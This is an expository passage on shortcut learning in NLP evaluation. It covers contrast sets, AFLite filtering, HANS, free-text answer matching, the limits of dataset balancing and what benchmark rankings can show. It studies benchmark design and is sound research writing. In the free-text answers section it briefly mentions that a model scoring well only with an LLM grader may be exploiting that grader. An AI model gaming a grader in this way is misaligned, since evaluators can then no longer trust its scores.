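| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither half of the item reveals the code on its own. If the nine combinations are equally common, the single-word test doesn't detect the code either, because z is zero for every code word. A model that sees both halves can still score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

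Real data contain weaker versions of this. A BERT classifier that saw only SNLI's hypotheses classified 70.1% of the items correctly. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of those items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The noun alone doesn't show whether the boy is crying, but children in training captions that end with "camera" are often smiling at it, which makes a hypothesis that they are crying a contradiction.

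An auditor could extend the single-word test to pairs, with one word from the premise and one from the hypothesis. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has 784 million possible pairs. After a Bonferroni correction, z would have to exceed about 6.7, and most pairs occur too rarely to reach that threshold.

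## How to build evaluation data that resists shortcuts

No audit can rule out every clue, so designers also try to build items on which known shortcuts give no advantage. All of their methods have drawbacks, and several can introduce a new shortcut while removing another.

### Small edits that change the answer

A contrast set consists of a test item and slightly edited copies of it, most with a different gold label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova, et al., 2020) recommends that a dataset's own designers write the copies. The designers list the abilities they want to test, pick items from the test set, and make small edits that change the answer but keep any words a model could use as a shortcut. They don't consult a model while editing, because that would tailor the items to that model's weaknesses.

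One dataset asks whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that school uniforms emphasise economic divisions opposes the claim that pupils should wear uniforms, but supports the claim that schools should ban them. A system that ignores the claim will give the same answer both times and be right once, as it would on Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table gives four of the results as percentages. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model answered the original and every edited copy correctly.

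| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Claims and statements (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Sentences about two images (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items were not much harder for people. On film reviews, people scored 0.4 points lower on the edited items, while the model scored 9.6 points lower. Across the four datasets with human scores, the largest human drop was 6.8 points, on a dataset where the model dropped 15.1.

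Low consistency is harder to interpret, because a model needs several right answers to earn one point. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, the film-review model would get both right about 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), close to its actual 77.8%. The phrase-attachment system had to decide which word a phrase belongs with. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last phrase belongs with "demanded", but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" it belongs with "talks". Unrelated errors would give a consistency of about 30%, and the lowest value possible with the system's two scores is 10.7%. Its actual consistency was 17.3%, so it seldom changed its answer when the phrase changed.

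Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items took 17 to 50 hours, but the phrase-attachment items took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model has the ability being tested, since nobody can write every possible edit.

An edit exposes a shortcut only if it changes the label without also changing the shortcut's prediction. Swapping the premise and hypothesis therefore doesn't work for verb frequency, because the swap also reverses which verb is more frequent. Negating both sentences does:

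| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She strolled to the shop | She went to the shop | Entails | Entails |
| She went to the shop | She strolled to the shop | Doesn't entail | Doesn't entail |
| She didn't stroll to the shop | She didn't go to the shop | Doesn't entail | Entails |
| She didn't go to the shop | She didn't stroll to the shop | Entails | Doesn't entail |

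On these four items, a rule based on frequency alone scores 50%, and so does a rule based on negation alone.

### Removing the items that simple models solve

Contrast sets require designers to know which abilities to test. Adversarial filtering instead removes the examples that a simple model solves easily. The best-known algorithm, AFLite, was developed for *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of commonsense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

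1. Fine-tune a language model, the adversary, on a small part of the data and use it to convert the remaining items to vectors. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items for this and then discarded them.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. For each item, calculate how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it were right.
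4. Remove the items with the highest scores above a threshold, and repeat until few items qualify.

Dataset builders can use the filtering algorithm AFLite without identifying the shortcut in advance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite removes items with previously unknown biases. But the algorithm also removes items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested AFLite on two inference datasets and two commonsense datasets. They used 18 models both as adversaries to filter the data and as the models evaluated on it. Most models scored 80% to 90% on MultiNLI before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

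The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. Some of this was noise, because nearly all scores were between 35% and 45% and a few items could change a model's rank. But when the filter used the same pretrained model as the system being tested, that system usually fell several places and never rose, which noise can't easily explain. The filter had partly selected items that were hard for that particular model.

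In the two inference datasets, where five people had labelled each item, filtering with stronger adversaries also left items on which the labellers agreed less. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Combining several adversaries might make the filter fairer to individual models, but would not solve this problem.

A filter can reverse a shortcut. Suppose choosing the more frequent word is right for 800 of 1,000 pairs. If the classifiers learn this rule and the filter removes all 800 at once, choosing the rarer word will be right for every remaining pair. The original algorithm limits how many items it removes per round, so its classifiers can detect the imbalance as it develops. Phang and colleagues' version filters test items with classifiers trained on other data and has no such limit. They suggest a similar reversal may explain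 why some weak models scored below chance on the filtered sets.

People can also write items to defeat a particular model, as they did for *Adversarial NLI*. In its last two rounds, the writers worked against RoBERTa-large. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on those rounds, while most of the other models they tested scored at chance. There are too few such datasets to say how general this effect is.

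### Items on which the shortcut fails

Designers who suspect a specific shortcut can write items on which it gives the wrong answer. HANS, which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, does this for natural language inference. Models trained on ordinary inference data often predict that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of the premise's words. "The lawyer was followed by the judge" contains every word of "The lawyer followed the judge" but doesn't entail it. HANS also includes items on which the prediction is correct, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by always answering "doesn't entail".

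HANS builds its sentences from templates, which makes items easy to produce and gives designers close control over grammar. But it covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of, and templates have patterns of their own. A model trained on similar sentences could learn those patterns, so a good score after such training is weaker evidence that the model avoids shortcuts.

Picking the longer word would probably work well on a hypernymy test made up only of pairs like "beer" and "beverage", where the general word is rarer, because rare words tend to be longer. Adding an equal number of ordinary pairs, where the general word is more common, would hold a frequency rule to 50% accuracy and should weaken the length rule too.

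### Free-text answers

The surest way to prevent a model from using clues in the options of a multiple-choice test is to remove the options. Chandak and colleagues propose doing this through answer matching, in which the tested model is given only the question and writes an answer, and a second model judges whether that answer means the same as the reference answer.

They first compared scoring methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check free-text answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π:

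π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two methods agree on 90% of answers and each marks half of them correct, chance agreement is 50% and π is 0.8.

| Scoring method | π |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the option with the highest probability after the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as grader, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
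| Qwen3-1.7B, comparing with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, comparing with the reference answer | 0.98 |

When multiple choice and the program disagreed, it was mostly because the model chose the right option but gave a wrong free-text answer. A multiple-choice score is therefore poor evidence of whether a model can produce the answer. This doesn't prove that the model used a clue, since recognising an answer is a different and usually easier task than producing one.

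For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, people graded the free-text answers, and recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with one another. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% without the options, and the ranking of the models changed on both tests. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options. But more than half of the questions were unsuitable because they depended on their options or had several right answers, and the remaining questions were more concentrated in science and mathematics.

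Asking for free-text answers doesn't remove clues in the question. A model that answers "2" to every counting question in VSI-Bench would do just as well without options. The grader can also introduce a new shortcut if it accepts vague answers or answers that list several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores too, because a model that does well only with the grader may be exploiting it.

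Another reason to use more than one format is that the format itself can affect scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or score format ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The paper adapts the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a design from psychology in which researchers measure every trait by every method. If a model's apparent ability disappears when the format changes, the format was probably responsible for part of its score.

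### How much balancing is too much

Most of these methods try to balance the data so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing can't remove every shortcut and that complete balance would be harmful. It describes an arms race in which designers filter their data more aggressively and larger models soon solve the filtered datasets. On HellaSwag, which was filtered adversarially, the best score rose from 47% to 93%.

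Their first argument uses four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs would require adding longer phrases, which a model could also memorise. If designers balanced every combination up to the length of the longest item, each text would appear equally often with every label, leaving a model nothing to learn.

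One paper illustrates the danger of too much balance with a puzzle whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. It balances the pairs of digits by adding a copy of each example with an asterisk and the opposite answer. According to the paper, this leaves no information, but a model could still learn that the asterisk reverses the answer. Balancing the pairs therefore doesn't remove the signal, though balancing every combination of digits and asterisk would.

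The four sentence pairs about strolling have the same structure. Neither frequency nor negation alone predicts the label, but the two together always do. A system could learn that negation reverses the answer and still use frequency in place of the verbs' meanings. Designers can block this shortcut by adding pairs such as "eat" and "ingest", in which the more general verb is rarer. The verbs' meanings still determine the answer, so designers can balance a known shortcut without removing the ability being tested.

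Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that people need default assumptions because text leaves so much unsaid. For example, gifts usually make people happy, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. A model trained on data in which gifts disappointed people as often as they pleased them would not learn the first of these useful defaults. However, Schwartz and Stanovsky think models should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

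This argument is stronger for training data than for tests, because a balanced test only prevents a default from raising a model's score and doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge. But if a test is meant to measure common sense, knowing the defaults is part of that ability, so balancing them away would defeat the test's purpose.

"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) suggests richer contexts and letting models decline to answer as alternatives to balancing datasets. In one example, a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the writer could equally have been disappointed. Offering only two labels, with no option to abstain, encourages this kind of guess.

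### When a correlated feature is evidence

Researchers disagree about which correlations count as shortcuts. Some include only accidents of how a dataset was made, such as the word "sleeping" predicting contradiction. Others include any feature that stops predicting the label in new contexts. *Competency Problems* has the broadest definition, which includes any correlation between a single word and the label.

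Under a causal definition, a feature is a shortcut if changing it alone would not change the correct label. Suppose a word occurs 100 times per million words and then gains a new meaning that adds 40 uses. Its frequency rises to 140 because its meaning changed. If a news event had instead led people to use the old meaning 40 more times, the frequency would have risen just as much, but the correct label would be "unchanged". Frequency change is therefore a shortcut under this definition, even though it is real evidence that a word may have gained a meaning.

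Kaiser and colleagues applied this test to their system by giving every target word the same frequency, which removed the system's bias.

One objection is that the test doesn't identify everything that can mislead a model. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" usually changes a review's label, so the word passes, but a model that relies on it will still misread "not amazing". Another objection is that a feature often can't be changed alone. Replacing "go" with the rarer "proceed" also changes the tone. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that Jacob Eisenstein, who compared types of spurious correlation in causal terms in 2022, concluded that identifying the harmful ones takes knowledge of the subject.

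A more basic objection to the causal test is that good reasoning often uses evidence that isn't a cause. A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, even though pushing the needle down won't cause rain. The test therefore doesn't show that a system is wrong to use frequency. Whether it should use frequency depends on the purpose. A dictionary editor looking for words that may have new meanings can sensibly use rising frequency, but a researcher testing whether frequent words change more slowly can't use a measure that already depends on frequency.

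### More words, and words chosen at random

Kutuzov, Touileb and colleagues (2022) built *NorDiaChange*, a Norwegian benchmark of semantic change. They say that changes in frequency often accompany changes in meaning. For each of 40 words that they expected to have changed in meaning, they drew a random noun of similar frequency in both periods. In the two finished sets of 40 words, frequency change correlated with the gold scores at only −0.06 and 0.11. With so few words, the second figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.41.

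The designers had checked that none of the random nouns had a known change in meaning, but four of them were among the ten most changed words (the top five from each set). A dataset limited to words that experts suspected of changing would have missed these four.

Phan-Tat and colleagues call for larger word lists and for tests that cover whole vocabularies. On SemEval's lists, one more correct answer raises accuracy by two to three percentage points. To reduce the margin of error to five points, a benchmark would need about 384 words:

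n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 384

With a fixed budget, designers have to choose between more words and more reliable labels. *NorDiaChange* used 26,730 judgments for 80 words, and its three annotators received about 1,300 euros each after tax, or 49 euros per word in total. At that rate, 384 words would cost about 19,000 euros, even with only 11 uses of most words from each period. With so few uses, an unchanged word with two equally common senses would get an average change score of about 0.14 from sampling alone, compared with 0.05 for 100 uses.

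Random selection is uncommon in language-model benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark articles and found that 17.1% chose at least some items at random and 7.0% chose all of them that way. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. Such data can have hidden regularities. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

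### What to report and what it can establish

Designers who can't afford new items can still report more about the ones they have. Suppose frequency gives the right answer on 800 of 1,000 items and the wrong one on the other 200. Three invented systems could have the same overall accuracy:

| | Items that fit frequency (%) | Items that oppose it (%) | Overall (%) | Average of the two groups (%) |
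| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency baseline | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 65 |
| System B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Reporting separate scores takes almost no extra work, but someone should recheck the labels of the opposing items, where mistakes tend to be more common. In their review, Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and only 32.4% compared models with people. In their checklist, they ask designers to check whether models' errors correlate with something other than the ability being tested. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

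Some researchers defend benchmarks by arguing that they rank models well even if individual scores are misleading. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this argument in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He says that accuracy on image benchmarks changes from one dataset to another, but the order of the models largely stays the same. This was true even on ImageNot, a noisy dataset that researchers designed to be as different as possible from the standard ImageNet.

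Hardt thinks this stability is weaker for language models. They train on unknown parts of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Rankings that combine many tasks can also change when someone adds a weak model. To correct for unequal preparation, he suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing. If that data contains a shortcut, however, fine-tuning can teach it to every model. In Cheng and colleagues' inference tests, for example, fine-tuning widened the frequency gap.

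A stable ranking also doesn't show which ability produced it. Desai and colleagues found that rankings often agreed as closely across benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as across benchmarks for the same capability. Among safety benchmarks, even those assigned to the same concept often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their designers defined it differently.

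How much shortcuts matter depends on what a benchmark is used to claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes between using a benchmark to track engineering progress, to evaluate forecasts that inform policy, and to study how predictable people's lives are, and sets out the assumptions behind such inferences. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, similarly argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A hypernymy test in which frequency usually gives the right answer might still show that one model is better than its predecessor, but it couldn't show that either model has learned that a beverage isn't a kind of beer.
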